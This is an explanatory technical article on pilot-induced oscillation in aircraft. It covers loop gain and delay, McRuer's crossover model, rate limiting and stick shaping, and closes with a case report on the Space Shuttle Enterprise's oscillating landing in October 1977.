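# Pilot-induced oscillation: how delayed human correction can destabilize a system

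## The pilot and the aircraft as one feedback loop

The US military standard for flying qualities defines pilot-induced oscillations (PIOs) as "sustained or uncontrollable oscillations resulting from efforts of the pilot to control the aircraft." In a typical case the nose rises, the pilot pushes it down, it drops too far, the pilot pulls it back up, and the swings continue or grow. This can happen even when nothing on the aircraft is broken. Klyde (2022) cites this definition in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, a dissertation that collects some three decades of work on the problem. He traces PIOs back to the Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903, which was unstable in pitch and barely controllable. They have since occurred in fighters, airliners, business jets and helicopters.

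PIO is one kind of aircraft-pilot coupling (APC), which covers all unwanted motions, oscillating or not, that come from the interaction of pilot and aircraft. A standard reference for both terms is the National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), which a committee of specialists wrote at NASA's request after several accidents and incidents in new aircraft. The mechanism needs a person, a process that responds late and a reason to correct hard. None of these is specific to flying, so it may also affect people who correct other fast processes, including AI systems.

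### Around the loop

Suppose a pilot who is about to land sees that the nose is two degrees lower than intended. This difference is the error. The pilot pulls the stick, the flight control system moves a control surface at the tail, and the air pushing on that surface rotates the aircraft. The pilot then sees a new angle and a new error, and corrects again. Engineers call this a closed loop because each correction depends on the results of earlier ones.

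The pilot flies the effective aircraft, meaning the aircraft together with its flight control system. On older aircraft, cables and rods ran from the stick to the control surfaces, or to the hydraulic valves that moved them. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's inputs travel as electrical signals, usually through computers that designers can program to scale the inputs, add commands that steady the aircraft, or apply different rules in different phases of flight. So two aircraft with the same wings and tail can feel quite different to fly, and one aircraft can feel different at different times during a single flight.

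One of the two properties of the loop that matter most is gain, the size of the correction for a given error. A relaxed pilot answers a two-degree error with a small pull, while a pilot who is in a hurry or close to the ground pulls harder and so has a higher pilot gain. The effective aircraft also has a gain, since the same pull produces more rotation in a sensitive aircraft than in a sluggish one. The two gains multiply, so doubling either one has the same effect on the loop.

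The other property is loop delay, the total time from an error to the effect of its correction. Part of it is the time the pilot takes to notice the error and move an arm. The computers then take time to filter and process the signal, the actuator takes time to move the control surface, and the airframe takes time to start rotating. The National Research Council committee put the typical separation between the pilot's command and the surface's response in fly-by-wire aircraft at tenths of a second.

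### A correction that comes half a cycle late

A slow shower shows how delays of tenths of a second, harmless for most purposes, can do damage. In *The shower equation*, Budd (2021) describes a bather who finds the water too cold and turns up the hot tap. The hot water is still in the pipes, so nothing changes at first and the bather turns the tap further. When the water arrives far too hot, the bather turns it down, again sees no immediate change, and ends up with water that is too cold. Budd's equation shows that the outcome depends on the delay multiplied by the strength of the correction, so a bather with slow pipes can still keep the temperature stable by correcting gently. If the product is small, the temperature settles smoothly. If it is somewhat larger, the temperature swings a few times before settling, and above a threshold the swings never die out.

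Suppose an aircraft's nose is swinging up and down in a regular rhythm, and the pilot always corrects the error visible at that moment. With almost no delay, a nose-down correction takes effect while the nose is still high, and the swing shrinks. If the correction takes effect half a cycle late, the nose is already at its lowest point, and the correction pushes it lower still. The pilot's next correction, nose-up, takes effect when the nose is high again. Each correction suits the error the pilot saw, but that error has reversed by the time the correction takes effect. With this delay, the oscillation continues if the corrections are large enough to replace the energy it loses in each cycle.

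Engineers express such lateness as phase lag, which is the delay as a fraction of the oscillation's cycle, measured in degrees. A full cycle is 360 degrees. The same delay causes a larger phase lag in a faster oscillation. A quarter-second delay is a lag of 45 degrees if the cycle lasts two seconds, but 180 degrees if it lasts half a second. The committee gives a range of 0.2 to 3 cycles per second for nearly all severe PIOs, so one cycle lasts between a third of a second and five seconds. At 3 cycles per second, a delay of about 0.17 seconds is a lag of 180 degrees.

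Klyde identifies a PIO on a flight recording by three features: there is an oscillation; the pilot's input is about 180 degrees out of phase with some response of the aircraft, such as its attitude; and the swings are large enough for the pilot to notice them and for the task to suffer. He includes the size condition because small, fast, out-of-phase oscillations also appear in recordings of good flying. He also distinguishes a PIO from ordinary overcontrol, though a recording alone may not show which one occurred. In ordinary overcontrol, the pilot drives the oscillation, while in a PIO the pilot is reacting to it and has to drop the original task to try to stop the motion. According to an article in Kitplanes, a magazine for people who build their own aircraft, the attempts to stop the oscillation drive it.

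### Most flying is open-loop

Modern aircraft are flyable despite delays of a few tenths of a second because most flying does not involve tight correction. According to the National Research Council committee, pilots perform most tasks with separate, skilled commands, which they have learned for each manoeuvre and apply without tracking the result from moment to moment. This is called open-loop flying. To turn, for example, the pilot rolls in with a practised movement, waits, and rolls out with another. The delay does not cause an oscillation because the pilot is not making a chain of corrections.

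Some tasks need continuous correction at high gain. The usual ones are landing, in-flight refuelling, close formation flying and target tracking. In refuelling, the pilot has to put a probe into a basket trailing behind the tanker, with inches to spare, and cannot do it by making one movement and waiting. Many of the reported events happened during these tasks, but pilots perform them every day without trouble, and the committee describes severe events as rare.

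Mild PIOs are common. Pilots use the word "bobble" for a brief, small oscillation that follows a moment of excessive gain and dies out by itself. Pilots who are new to an aircraft also tend to oscillate while they learn how it responds. Of 15 oscillation incidents in testing of the Swedish Saab J-35 fighter in 1960, seven happened to a pilot who was flying the type for the first time. The immediate cure is to let go of the stick, which opens the loop and leaves the effective aircraft to steady itself, and the lasting cure is practice. Severe PIOs, by contrast, happen to pilots with long experience of the aircraft, often when the runway or the tanker is a few metres away and the pilot can neither let go nor lower the excessive gain.

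### Why the committee changed the name

The committee preferred "aircraft-pilot coupling" to "pilot-induced oscillation" for two reasons. "Pilot-induced" presumes that the pilot is to blame, but the committee judged that most severe events come from deficiencies in the design of the aircraft, above all its flight control system. The committee also wanted a term that covers events without oscillation, including some in which lags build up between the pilot's commands and the control surfaces until the aircraft departs from the path the pilot intended. For events that do oscillate, the committee kept the abbreviation PIO but changed "induced" to "involved".

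The older name is still used. Klyde's 2022 title includes "pilot-induced", though he shares the committee's view that the oscillation results from unfavourable coupling between pilot and vehicle.

### Three categories

The committee sorted PIOs by how nonlinear the behaviour of the pilot and aircraft is. The engineer Duane McRuer had proposed this scheme in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior* (1995), a survey for NASA.

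In Category I the system is essentially linear, so twice the stick movement gives twice the response. Neither how the pilot flies nor how the aircraft responds changes during the event. The usual faults are too much lag in the effective aircraft or an unsuitable gain, which more often makes the aircraft too sensitive than too sluggish. Many Category I oscillations are harmless and occur while a pilot is learning. Those caused by excessive lag do not go away with practice, and the committee regarded such lag as a design flaw that should be removed for safety.

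Category II adds a limit on how far or how fast a control surface can move. The more important is the rate limit, the greatest speed the surface can reach or its designers allow. For example, suppose the limit is 40 degrees per second and the pilot moves the stick back and forth once a second. If the stick commands swings of 5 degrees either side of neutral, the surface needs at most about 31 degrees per second and follows closely. If the stick commands 20 degrees either side, the surface would need about 126 degrees per second. Instead it runs at its limit first one way and then the other, and reaches only 10 degrees either side. After the pilot reverses the stick, the surface keeps moving in the old direction until the returning command meets it a sixth of a second later. The larger command alone therefore adds 60 degrees of phase lag.

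A pilot in this position may get no warning. On some older aircraft the stick stiffened when the hydraulic valve reached its stop, so the pilot could feel the limit. A fly-by-wire stick has no mechanical connection to the surface, so it moves freely past the point where the surface can follow unless the designers build in artificial resistance. The aircraft responds less and later than the pilot expects, and the pilot naturally makes a larger input, which adds still more lag.

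In 1997, engineers still did not know how much rate limiting contributed to PIOs. In most recorded severe PIOs, the control surfaces moved at their maximum rate, but investigators had often attributed the onset to other causes, usually excessive time lag, and assumed that the surfaces reached the limit only after the oscillation had grown. The National Research Council committee thought that rate limiting might also trigger some severe PIOs and that engineers had paid too little attention to this possibility. It conceded that the process was neither well documented nor well understood.

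Category III covers events that depend on a sudden change in the pilot or the aircraft. The flight control system may switch modes, or the stick's sensitivity may jump when the pilot moves it past a certain point. The pilot may, for example, shift attention from one cue to another, or go from compensatory control (reacting to each error as it appears) to synchronous control (moving in step with an oscillation that has become predictable). Analysts then have to study at least two systems, one before the change and one after it, and piloting habits that suit the first can be badly wrong for the second.

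The boundaries between the categories are not sharp, and the committee lists one landing incident as "Category II or III". The category numbers do not rank danger, since severe oscillations occur in all three. According to Klyde, Category I dominates in flight research but is the least common in operational flying, Category II accounts for most of the severe events, and Category III is rare and always severe. In both Categories II and III, the aircraft can handle well until the oscillation starts, an abrupt change that test pilots call a "cliff".

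### What a severe event needs

Three things have to meet, on the committee's account:

- a pilot working hard at a demanding task, which usually means high gain;
- an effective aircraft with unfavourable dynamics, such as too much lag or a limit within easy reach;
- a trigger, the event that starts the oscillation in a loop already prone to it.

This explains why the same aircraft can land hundreds of times without incident and then oscillate violently on the next landing. The poor dynamics were always present, and the pilot's gain had been high before, but nothing had triggered an oscillation.

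Triggers come from outside the aircraft, from the aircraft or from the pilot. A gust or the sudden threat of a collision can force large, fast control movements. A failed sensor or a change of control mode can leave the pilot flying an aircraft that no longer behaves as expected. Even a loose seat has set off an event, by altering the accelerations the pilot felt. Stress can raise a pilot's gain or narrow attention to a single cue. The National Research Council committee states that aircraft-pilot coupling (APC) events do not occur without a transient trigger. This seems sound as a description of the recorded cases, but it is hard to test because investigators look for the trigger after the event, and there are so many candidates that they will usually find one.

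Automation can be one trigger for PIO. While an autopilot is flying, the pilot supervises from outside the loop and may have to take over at short notice after the aircraft's behaviour has changed. Ice on the wings, for example, can degrade an aircraft's response while the autopilot masks the change. The pilot then makes corrections based on an outdated understanding of the aircraft. The committee's incident data pointed to a higher potential for PIO in such sudden takeovers.

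## Theory: why delay limits how hard a pilot can correct

How much lag a control loop can tolerate depends on its gain, and calculating this trade-off requires mathematical models of both the pilot and the aircraft. For decades designers had no such model of the pilot. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, write that designers relied heavily on intuition and trial and error, although the engineer Koppen had argued before the Second World War that good design requires some knowledge of both the airplane and its pilot.

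In *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems*, McRuer, Graham and colleagues (1965) attribute the difficulty of describing pilots to their "enormously adaptive nature", meaning that they adjust to whatever they fly. The crossover model, which engineers associate with McRuer, avoids this difficulty by describing the pilot and the aircraft together.

### The crossover model

In one tracking task, a pilot rolls the aircraft to keep a moving line on a screen level. When the pilot moves the stick, the aircraft responds with a lag, because its rolling speed takes a moment to build up. *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory* (Klyde, McRuer and Myers, 1995), a report for the US Air Force, compares the recorded error in such a task with the recorded stick movement. Passing the stick record through the same lag and then shifting it in time makes it closely resemble the error record. So the pilot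 has learned to lead the aircraft by just enough to cancel its lag, and the pilot's remaining imperfection behaves like a plain delay.

Trained pilots who give a task their full attention make this kind of adjustment for a wide range of aircraft. A sluggish aircraft gets more anticipation, and an oversensitive one gets smaller stick movements. The combination of pilot and aircraft therefore comes out much the same each time:

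pilot × aircraft = w · e^(−jωT) / (jω)

Here ω is the frequency of an oscillation in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 radians per second), w is the crossover frequency, and T is the loop delay. The term 1/(jω) represents an integrator, which accumulates its input. For example, if the pilot holds the stick to one side, the aircraft's bank angle keeps growing. The crossover frequency w measures how hard the pilot and aircraft together correct an error. If w is 4 radians per second and there is no delay, a one-degree error shrinks at four degrees per second at first, and about a third of it is left after a quarter of a second.

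The integrator multiplies an oscillation's size by w/ω, so the loop corrects slow errors strongly and fast ones weakly. The integrator also delays the oscillation by 90 degrees. The term e^(−jωT) doesn't change the size but adds a further lag of ωT radians. The gain around the loop is one at the crossover frequency, where ω equals w. The model is meant to be accurate only near crossover, which is enough for most purposes because the loop's behavior there determines whether it is stable.

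### How much delay the loop can take

At crossover a correction is as large as the error that caused it, so a total lag of half a cycle is enough to sustain an oscillation. The lag at crossover is 90 degrees from the integrator plus w·T from the delay. What is left before 180 degrees is the phase margin:

phase margin = 90° − w·T (with w·T converted to degrees)

The phase margin reaches zero when w·T equals π/2, so the highest stable crossover frequency is π/(2T). An oscillation at that limit has a period of 4T. A delay of only a quarter cycle is enough to reach the limit because the integrator already adds a quarter cycle of lag.

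Suppose a pilot corrects with w at 4 radians per second, first in a loop with a 0.3-second delay and then in one with a 0.5-second delay.

| | T = 0.3 s | T = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Phase margin at w = 4 rad/s | 21° | −25° |
| Highest stable w | 5.2 rad/s | 3.1 rad/s |
| Period at that limit | 1.2 s | 2.0 s |
| Size of each swing relative to the one before, at w = 4 rad/s | 0.44 | 1.9 |

The pilot responds the same way in both loops, but a disturbance dies out within a few swings in the faster loop and grows in the slower one. In the slower loop, each swing is nearly twice the last, and after four cycles the error is about thirteen times its original size. To restore the 21-degree margin, the pilot would have to lower w to 2.4, which means correcting 40 percent less strongly and taking two-thirds longer to remove an error. That may be too long near a runway.

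The crossover model has the same three kinds of outcome as Budd's shower equation, and the product w·T determines which one occurs in both. If w·T is below about 0.37, an error disappears without overshooting. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it swings back and forth before settling, and above 1.57 the swings grow. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a pilot would have to keep w under 1.2 radians per second to avoid overshoot.

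Pilots fly more aggressively than this in demanding tasks. Klyde and colleagues give 20 to 40 degrees as the usual phase margin for a pilot working with full attention, which in the crossover model puts w between 56 and 78 percent of its limit. A pilot who is tracking hard is thus never very far from an oscillation, even when flying well in a good aircraft. The pilot can vary gain most freely when the aircraft itself behaves like an integrator and needs no anticipation. Such an aircraft tolerates any pilot gain from zero up to about half the limit with only minor changes in character, and Klyde and colleagues treat this tolerance as the central mark of good flying qualities. Doubling the delay T halves the limit, and therefore halves the range of gains the aircraft tolerates.

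### Where the delay comes from

The T in the formula covers delays in the pilot's eyes, nerves and muscles and in the aircraft's stick mechanism, computers, actuators and flexing structure. Each behaves in its own way at high frequencies, but these details hardly matter near crossover, so engineers model them all as one effective delay.

The loop delay T can be estimated from the frequencies of actual oscillations. The National Research Council committee lists 2 to 5 radians per second as typical when the pilot is reacting to each error. If T equals π/(2w) at the stability limit, those frequencies correspond to delays of roughly 0.3 to 0.8 seconds for the pilot and aircraft combined. This estimate is valid only if the crossover model applies to those oscillations.

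The pilot's share of the delay varies. McRuer and Krendel plot a pilot's latency against the amount of anticipation the aircraft requires and against how rapidly the target moves. An awkward aircraft can therefore affect the loop both through its own lag and through the anticipation it requires of the pilot.

### When the pilot stops reacting

So far the pilot has been reacting to each error as it appears, which is called compensatory control. In pursuit control, the pilot can see the target and the aircraft separately, or can see what is coming, and so can act ahead of the error. Drivers do this when they look far down a winding road. Klyde and colleagues describe a driver on a narrow bridge who meets a truck and switches from watching the road ahead to watching the gap beside the truck. The driver goes back to correcting errors after they arise and steers less accurately, just when accuracy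 matters most. They think such switches in the cockpit are probably a major source of the upsets that set off PIOs.

Synchronous control appears once an oscillation is under way. At first the pilot does not notice that the motion is regular and corrects each error separately. After some cycles the pilot recognizes the pattern and begins to generate the same rhythm internally. People can match a regular oscillation of up to about 3 cycles per second without lag. They can even continue for a while after the display goes blank, although the rhythm drifts. This would be impossible if each movement were a reaction to something just seen.

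Engineers model such a pilot as a pure gain, meaning that the pilot moves the stick against the nose's deviation, in proportion to it and without delay. This model fits the usual pattern of a PIO in flight recordings, where stick and attitude are half a cycle apart. Because the pilot adds no lag, the aircraft has to supply all 180 degrees. If the aircraft behaves like an integrator with a delay of its own, the oscillation frequency is π/2 divided by that delay, and the pilot's reaction time does not affect it.

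To continue the example, suppose the pilot accounts for 0.2 seconds of the 0.5-second delay and the aircraft for 0.3. While the pilot is reacting to errors, the oscillation at the limit has a frequency of 3.1 radians per second. When the pilot starts moving in time with the oscillation, the frequency rises to 5.2. The committee's list is consistent with this increase, giving typical frequencies of 2 to 5 radians per second for compensatory events and 4 to 10 for synchronous ones.

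For test flights that deliberately provoked PIOs, engineers calculated frequencies for a lag-free pilot that were about 10 percent higher than those measured in flight. In the simple model, this difference corresponds to a small unexplained delay, about 0.03 seconds if the aircraft's own delay is 0.3 seconds. Treating the pilot as a pure gain is therefore a good approximation, though the real pilot in these flights seems to have had a slight lag. Klyde and colleagues caution that treating the stick movement as a response to the aircraft is not entirely legitimate, because the pilot generates the rhythm internally.

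Slow pilot reactions, the usual popular explanation for PIO, only partly explain how an oscillation starts. Reaction time is one of the terms in T, but the same pilot, with the same reaction time, can fly one aircraft smoothly and oscillate in another, so reaction time cannot account for the difference. It does not explain a fully developed synchronous oscillation at all. A pilot with faster reflexes would oscillate at the same frequency, which an engineer can calculate from the aircraft's characteristics alone.

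Oddly, the simple model predicts that a pilot oscillating at w = 4 should recover after falling into step with the oscillation. Falling into step removes the pilot's delay, which raises the highest gain at which the loop stays stable from 3.1 to 5.2 in the example. If the oscillation continues, either the pilot must also be correcting more strongly or the aircraft must have acquired more lag. The first is fairly likely in an emergency, and the second happens when the control surfaces can no longer keep up with the pilot's commands.

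### How a rate limit adds delay

The lag that a rate limit causes follows from geometry. Suppose the stick commands a sinusoidal oscillation of amplitude A and frequency ω, and the control surface can move no faster than V. If the command is fast and large enough, the surface always moves at V, first one way and then the other, so it traces a triangular wave while the command traces a sine wave.

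In a quarter of a cycle, which lasts π/(2ω), the surface travels from neutral to its furthest point, so that point is πV/(2ω). The surface turns round only when the returning command meets it, so the lag is the part of the cycle that a sine wave needs to fall from its peak A to the height πV/(2ω):

lag = arccos( πV / (2Aω) )

Klyde and colleagues simulated an actuator limited to 40 degrees per second and raised the amplitude of a 5 radian-per-second command in steps. At 5 degrees either side of neutral, the control surface accurately reproduced the command about 0.05 seconds late. At 9 degrees, the limit capped the speed during the fastest part of the movement, but the delay hardly changed. At 15 degrees, the surface was moving at full speed nearly all the time, and its position over time formed a triangular wave. The lags given below for 15 and 30 degrees come from the formula, which is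 meant for full saturation and slightly understates the lag of a real actuator.

| Command either side of neutral | Surface movement either side | Lag | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | about 5° | 14° | 0.05 s |
| 9° | about 9° | 14° | 0.05 s |
| 15° | 12.6° | 33° | 0.12 s |
| 30° | 12.6° | 65° | 0.23 s |

Beyond that point, the surface never moves more than 12.6 degrees either side at this frequency, however hard the pilot pulls. Pulling harder only increases the lag. As the command grows, the lag approaches 90 degrees, and the actuator then acts like a second integrator. Together, the two integrators add 180 degrees of lag, so any delay makes the loop unstable.

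Rate limiting also helps stabilize the loop, because the surface falls short of the command and this lowers the gain. It caps the size of the swings too, which Klyde and colleagues call "perhaps a lifesaver". But if the pilot responds by pulling harder, some of the lost gain returns.

### Why the onset is sudden

In a loop made only of gains and delays, the pilot would get some warning of instability, because disturbances would take longer to die out as the pilot's gain rose. The sudden loss of stability that test pilots describe as a cliff occurs because lag depends on amplitude.

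A control loop amplifies disturbances near its crossover frequency, and it amplifies them more as the phase margin shrinks. With a margin of 40 degrees, the error is about 1.5 times the disturbance. At 20 degrees it is 2.9 times, and at 10 degrees 5.7 times. If the actuator is rate-limited, a slightly larger error leads to a slightly larger stick movement, which saturates the actuator and adds lag. The lag reduces the phase margin, so the loop amplifies more and the error grows again. A small initial increase can therefore take the loop abruptly from small, well-damped movements to a large oscillation, an effect engineers call jump resonance.

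Two independent groups, in Germany and the United States, have linked rate limiting to jump resonance. A National Research Council committee worked through an example using the crossover model and found that the rate limit could destabilize the loop only if the loop was already tight, with a phase margin under 20 degrees. Past that point, the loop became unstable immediately and settled into a limit cycle, an oscillation of constant size.

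The figure of 20 degrees is easy to check. In a steady oscillation the lags must add up to 180 degrees: 90 from the integrator, ωT from the delay and the rest from the actuator. The gain must equal one. It is the product of w/ω, the fraction of the commanded movement that the surface achieves, and 8/π² (about 0.81), which is the part of a triangular wave that acts like a sine wave at the basic frequency. Put together, the two conditions become

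sin(ωT) / (ωT) = π² / (8·w·T)

The left side is always below one, so w·T must exceed π²/8 radians, or about 71 degrees, which leaves a phase margin of less than 19 degrees. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, w must be above roughly 4.1 radians per second, while the loop remains stable for small movements up to 5.2. Between these two values, the aircraft handles normally and small disturbances die out, but a large one can start an oscillation that persists. The pilot in the earlier example, at 4 radians per second, is just below this range. The limits of the range are approximate because the calculation simplifies the shape of the waves.

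The committee's example from flight is an F-14 fighter testing a backup control system, which cut the maximum speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The crew approached a tanker in careful stages, and the handling was excellent to within about five feet of the refuelling basket. When the probe touched the basket, the aircraft went into a violent oscillation. Recordings of a later, similar event showed that the pilot's movements had tripled in size in the last seconds, because the pilot had stopped flying formation on the tanker and started aiming at the basket, which required accuracy to within inches. By the formula above, tripling the command to an actuator on the edge of full saturation produces about 70 degrees of lag.

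Such coincidences of gain, amplitude and limit are rare. The committee thinks this is one reason why simulators and even flight tests can miss a cliff, and why approaching the dangerous condition gradually gives false reassurance. A tester can use the calculation to decide where to look, but only if they already know roughly how high the pilot's gain will go.

### Stick shaping and the gain margin

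A loop also has a gain margin, the factor by which its gain can rise before it goes unstable. The committee reports a measured gain margin of about 1.5 for a pilot in tight tracking, so the loop runs at about two-thirds of its limiting gain. In the crossover model, a loop at two-thirds of its limit has a phase margin of 30 degrees, in the middle of the range that Klyde and colleagues give. Raising that loop's gain by half would remove both margins.

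In most fly-by-wire aircraft, the gain from stick to control surface rises as the stick moves further from neutral. Designers make the slope shallow near neutral for precise work, then steeper so that full stick still gives full surface travel. The steep slope is commonly about three times the shallow one. If the shallow zone ends at a stick movement of a, a larger movement A produces an average gain of 3 − 2a/A times the original, which reaches 1.5 when A is four-thirds of a. A pilot working hard inside the shallow zone with a gain margin of 1.5 therefore uses up the whole margin by moving the stick a third further than the zone's edge.

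The committee used the gain at the furthest point of the swing. Averaging the gain over the whole cycle, as engineers do for rate limits, gives a critical movement closer to 1.6 times a. A startled pilot will easily make a movement of either size. The committee lists this kind of shaping among the causes of severe PIOs, including the YF-22 accident.

Stick shaping and rate limiting also reinforce each other. If the shaping slope triples beyond a stick movement of a, doubling the movement from a to 2a quadruples the command to the surface. A command that was well below the rate limit may then far exceed it, adding lag to the loop just as its gain margin shrinks.

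No calculation gives the right slopes in advance. Klyde and colleagues report that settling on the side-mounted stick for the F-16 fighter took 155 flights, with 34 pilots and 19 combinations of stick and filter. Ground simulators that do not move typically lead to gains that are too high, because pilots in them tend to ask for a very responsive aircraft and often revise their opinion once they feel the real motion.

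A pilot can compensate for an aircraft gain that differs from the ideal, as long as it stays constant. If the aircraft is twice as sensitive as expected, the pilot halves the stick movements, and w returns to its previous value. In the experiments that Klyde and colleagues cite, changing the aircraft gain by 50 percent either way from its best value worsened ratings by no more than one point on the ten-point Cooper-Harper scale, on which pilots score how hard an aircraft is to fly. Shaping causes trouble because it changes the gain within a single movement, faster than anyone can adapt.

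### What the models leave out

The crossover model treats w and T as fixed for the duration of the event and assumes the pilot only corrects errors. Real pilots also anticipate. In pursuit control, and even more in the practised open-loop movements that make up most flying, they act before an error exists and can do much better than an error-correcting loop with the same delay. In 1974, McRuer and Krendel supplemented the basic model with a dual-mode version for sudden large changes, in which the pilot first makes a prepared movement and then corrects the remaining error. Anticipation reduces how often the pilot needs to correct errors, but it does not change how the error-correcting part of the loop behaves, so the stability limit still applies to that part.

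The crossover form also leaves out learning. It describes a pilot who has finished adapting to the aircraft, but not how long this takes. This omission matters most when the aircraft changes in mid-task. For anything from one or two reaction times to many seconds afterwards, the pilot keeps applying the habits that suited the aircraft before it changed. Klyde and colleagues call this period post-transition retention.

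Suppose the loop delay is 0.3 seconds and the pilot is working at w = 3.5, with the usual gain margin of 1.5. A change of control mode then doubles the aircraft's gain. Until the pilot adapts, w is 7, above the limit of 5.2, and the swings more than double every 1.1 seconds. A disturbance grows about eightfold if the pilot takes three seconds to adapt, but very little happens if the pilot adapts within half a second. The outcome depends almost entirely on how quickly the pilot adapts, which the model does not include.

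Klyde and colleagues consider the move from compensatory to synchronous control the most common change of pilot behaviour in PIOs, but they concede that it is not well understood. The models describe only the pilot's behaviour before and after the change. Another proposal is that when an aircraft is close to oscillating, the pilot switches from controlling the nose angle to controlling the acceleration felt in the seat. Klyde and colleagues find this idea useful, partly because it could explain why simulators without motion, where the pilot feels no such acceleration, so often fail to reproduce PIOs.

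The single delay T is also too crude away from crossover. At 2 to 3 cycles per second, the arm muscles resonate, and the arm's weight can move the stick when the aircraft lurches. Engineers study oscillations in that range with more detailed models that represent the arm and the stick explicitly. In 1995 there was still no satisfactory theory for motions that involve pitch and roll at once.

Later work has kept the form of the crossover model but let its parameters vary over time. *Development and Application of a Hybrid Control Theory Model* presents a system, based on McRuer's model, that continuously tracks a pilot's gain and delay separately for each axis. The system is meant to detect problems between crew and machine on the flight deck from changes in these two values. Such a tracker could show w rising or T lengthening during an approach, changes that a fixed model averages out. To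 predict the next few seconds, it would also need a rule for how the pilot will change, and the crossover model describes only the behavior a well-adapted pilot settles into.

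## Case report: the Space Shuttle Enterprise landing of October 1977

On 26 October 1977 the Space Shuttle Enterprise oscillated first in pitch and then in roll while landing at Edwards Air Force Base in California. NASA used Enterprise, a test vehicle without working engines, to find out whether a crew could land the shuttle by hand as a glider, since a shuttle returning from orbit would have no engine power. A modified Boeing 747 carried Enterprise into the air on its back and released it. On-board instruments recorded the pilot's inputs and the movements of the control surfaces.

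The shuttle was a fly-by-wire aircraft whose computers controlled both pitch and roll with the elevons, which were hinged along the rear edge of the wings. The elevons moved together to pitch the nose up or down and in opposite directions to roll. On the last landing, pitch and roll control competed for the elevons.

### Four landings on the lakebed

According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Orbiter Approach and Landing Test Final Evaluation Report* (1978), Enterprise made five free flights between August and October 1977. The first four ended on a dry lakebed, where landing long had no consequences. The crew touched down about a mile beyond the predicted point on the first flight, and between 500 and 800 feet beyond it on the next three. Pilots gave the handling Cooper-Harper ratings between 1.5 and 2, close to the best possible. After the fourth flight, the crew reported no tendency towards pilot-induced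 oscillation and said that the Orbiter generally flew better than the aircraft they had trained in.

The fifth flight had a much narrower target. Fred Haise, the commander, and Gordon Fullerton, the pilot, were to land on a 15,000-foot concrete runway, touching down 5,000 feet past its threshold at 185 knots, plus or minus 5 knots. They had flown the first and third flights together and had practised this approach many times. In 78 simulator runs with varying winds, the speed at the planned touchdown point averaged 185 knots but ranged from 164 to 208.

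### Two minutes from release to touchdown

Small deviations added up on the way down. The crew of a chase aircraft reported the 747 clear sooner than in the simulations, so Haise began his dive 1,200 feet too far from the runway and was low at first. Enterprise then drifted above the planned path. Haise lowered the nose and opened the speed brakes to about 80 percent. When he started to flatten the descent 2,000 feet above the ground, he was four knots too fast. A tailwind that changed with height made matters worse, and at the runway threshold he was 20 knots too fast. He opened the speed brakes again. Based on the fourth flight, this should have left him slow at the touchdown point, but Fullerton was still calling out 200 knots within 500 feet of the line.

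Four feet above the runway, Enterprise seemed to "hang up". Haise pushed the stick forward to land, apparently without effect. In *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities*, Powers gives a reason height was so hard to control. The elevons raise the nose by deflecting upwards, which reduces the wing's lift, so the aircraft sinks before it climbs. Pushing the stick forward should briefly add lift. The cockpit also sits near the point about which the aircraft rotates, and the pilot cannot detect any movement there for about half a second.

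Haise nearly touched down, rose slightly, and then landed softly with the wings level, about 1,000 feet beyond the planned point. Enterprise then skipped back into the air and rolled to the right. The nose had been oscillating for the eight seconds before the soft touchdown, but neither crew member had noticed. According to NASA, they had few cues. The pitch attitude changed by no more than a degree either way, the cockpit's position kept them from feeling the accelerations, and the shuttle's nose slopes away too steeply for the crew to see it. The stick was also light. Haise thought his movements were small, but the recordings show that he used up to half of the stick's travel.

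The pitch oscillation led to one in roll. Pitch commands kept the elevons moving at their maximum speed, and the computers gave pitch priority over roll, so some of Haise's roll commands produced no response. When a wing dropped slightly, he corrected more than the small bank angle required and overshot. After the skip he tried to level the wings, and for four seconds Enterprise rocked about five degrees each way. This time he could tell that something was wrong, because his inputs felt abnormally large and the aircraft lagged behind them, which it had not done on earlier flights.

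Haise released the controller for a moment on a cue from Fullerton, and the rolling died out quickly. He held the aircraft five or six feet above the runway while it settled, accepted a firmer landing than usual because the speed was falling, and touched down again six seconds after the first contact. The left wheel came off the ground again for about two seconds, and the rest of the rollout was normal.

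Opening the loop stopped the roll oscillation, as theory predicts. Haise had no reason to do the same in pitch because he did not know the pitch was oscillating too. By Klyde's criteria, which require swings large enough for the pilot to notice, the pitch motion is a borderline case of PIO, even though it spoiled the landing.

### What the instruments recorded

Smith (1981), in *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, reports stick movements of more than 20 degrees peak to peak at about 0.5 cycles per second. The pitch rate varied over a range of 7 degrees per second, and the oscillation neither grew nor died out. Including the roll, the oscillations lasted more than 12 seconds. NASA's assessment puts the frequency at 0.6 cycles per second.

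The flight computers limited the elevons to 20 degrees per second. NASA describes them as rate-limited for most of the eight seconds, but how much of the time they moved at the limit is less clear. At the oscillation's frequencies, an elevon moving constantly at 20 degrees per second would travel 17 to 20 degrees between reversals. NASA gives a peak-to-peak movement of 12 degrees, and Smith gives an average of about 15. The elevons were therefore probably at the limit for much of each cycle, but not all of it.

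### Smith's calculation

Smith, who worked at NASA's Dryden flight research centre, set out to calculate how rate limiting, dead time (a delay before any response begins) and stick shaping combine. Rate limiting and stick shaping act differently on large and small movements, so the usual linear methods do not apply to the whole system. He chose a size and frequency of stick movement and followed that oscillation through each part of the control system, noting how much it grew or shrank and how far it fell behind. He treated the pilot as a pure gain, so the aircraft had to supply all 180 degrees of lag, and looked for the smallest pilot gain that could sustain an oscillation.

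The shaping made the stick progressively more sensitive. If the stick moves by x degrees, and one ignores a small dead zone around neutral, the computers received

output = (0.36 + 0.0484·|x|) · x

The table sets the resulting gain beside Smith's results for the elevons, with a dead time of 0.1 seconds.

| Stick movement either side | Output per degree of stick | When the elevons hit the rate limit |
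|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.60 | not at any frequency up to 8 rad/s |
| 10° | 0.84 | fully limited from about 3.5 rad/s |
| 15° | 1.09 | limiting begins at about 2 rad/s |

Haise's movements, about 10 degrees either side at 3 to 3.5 radians per second, fell just short of full limiting. If they had been half that size, the system would have behaved linearly.

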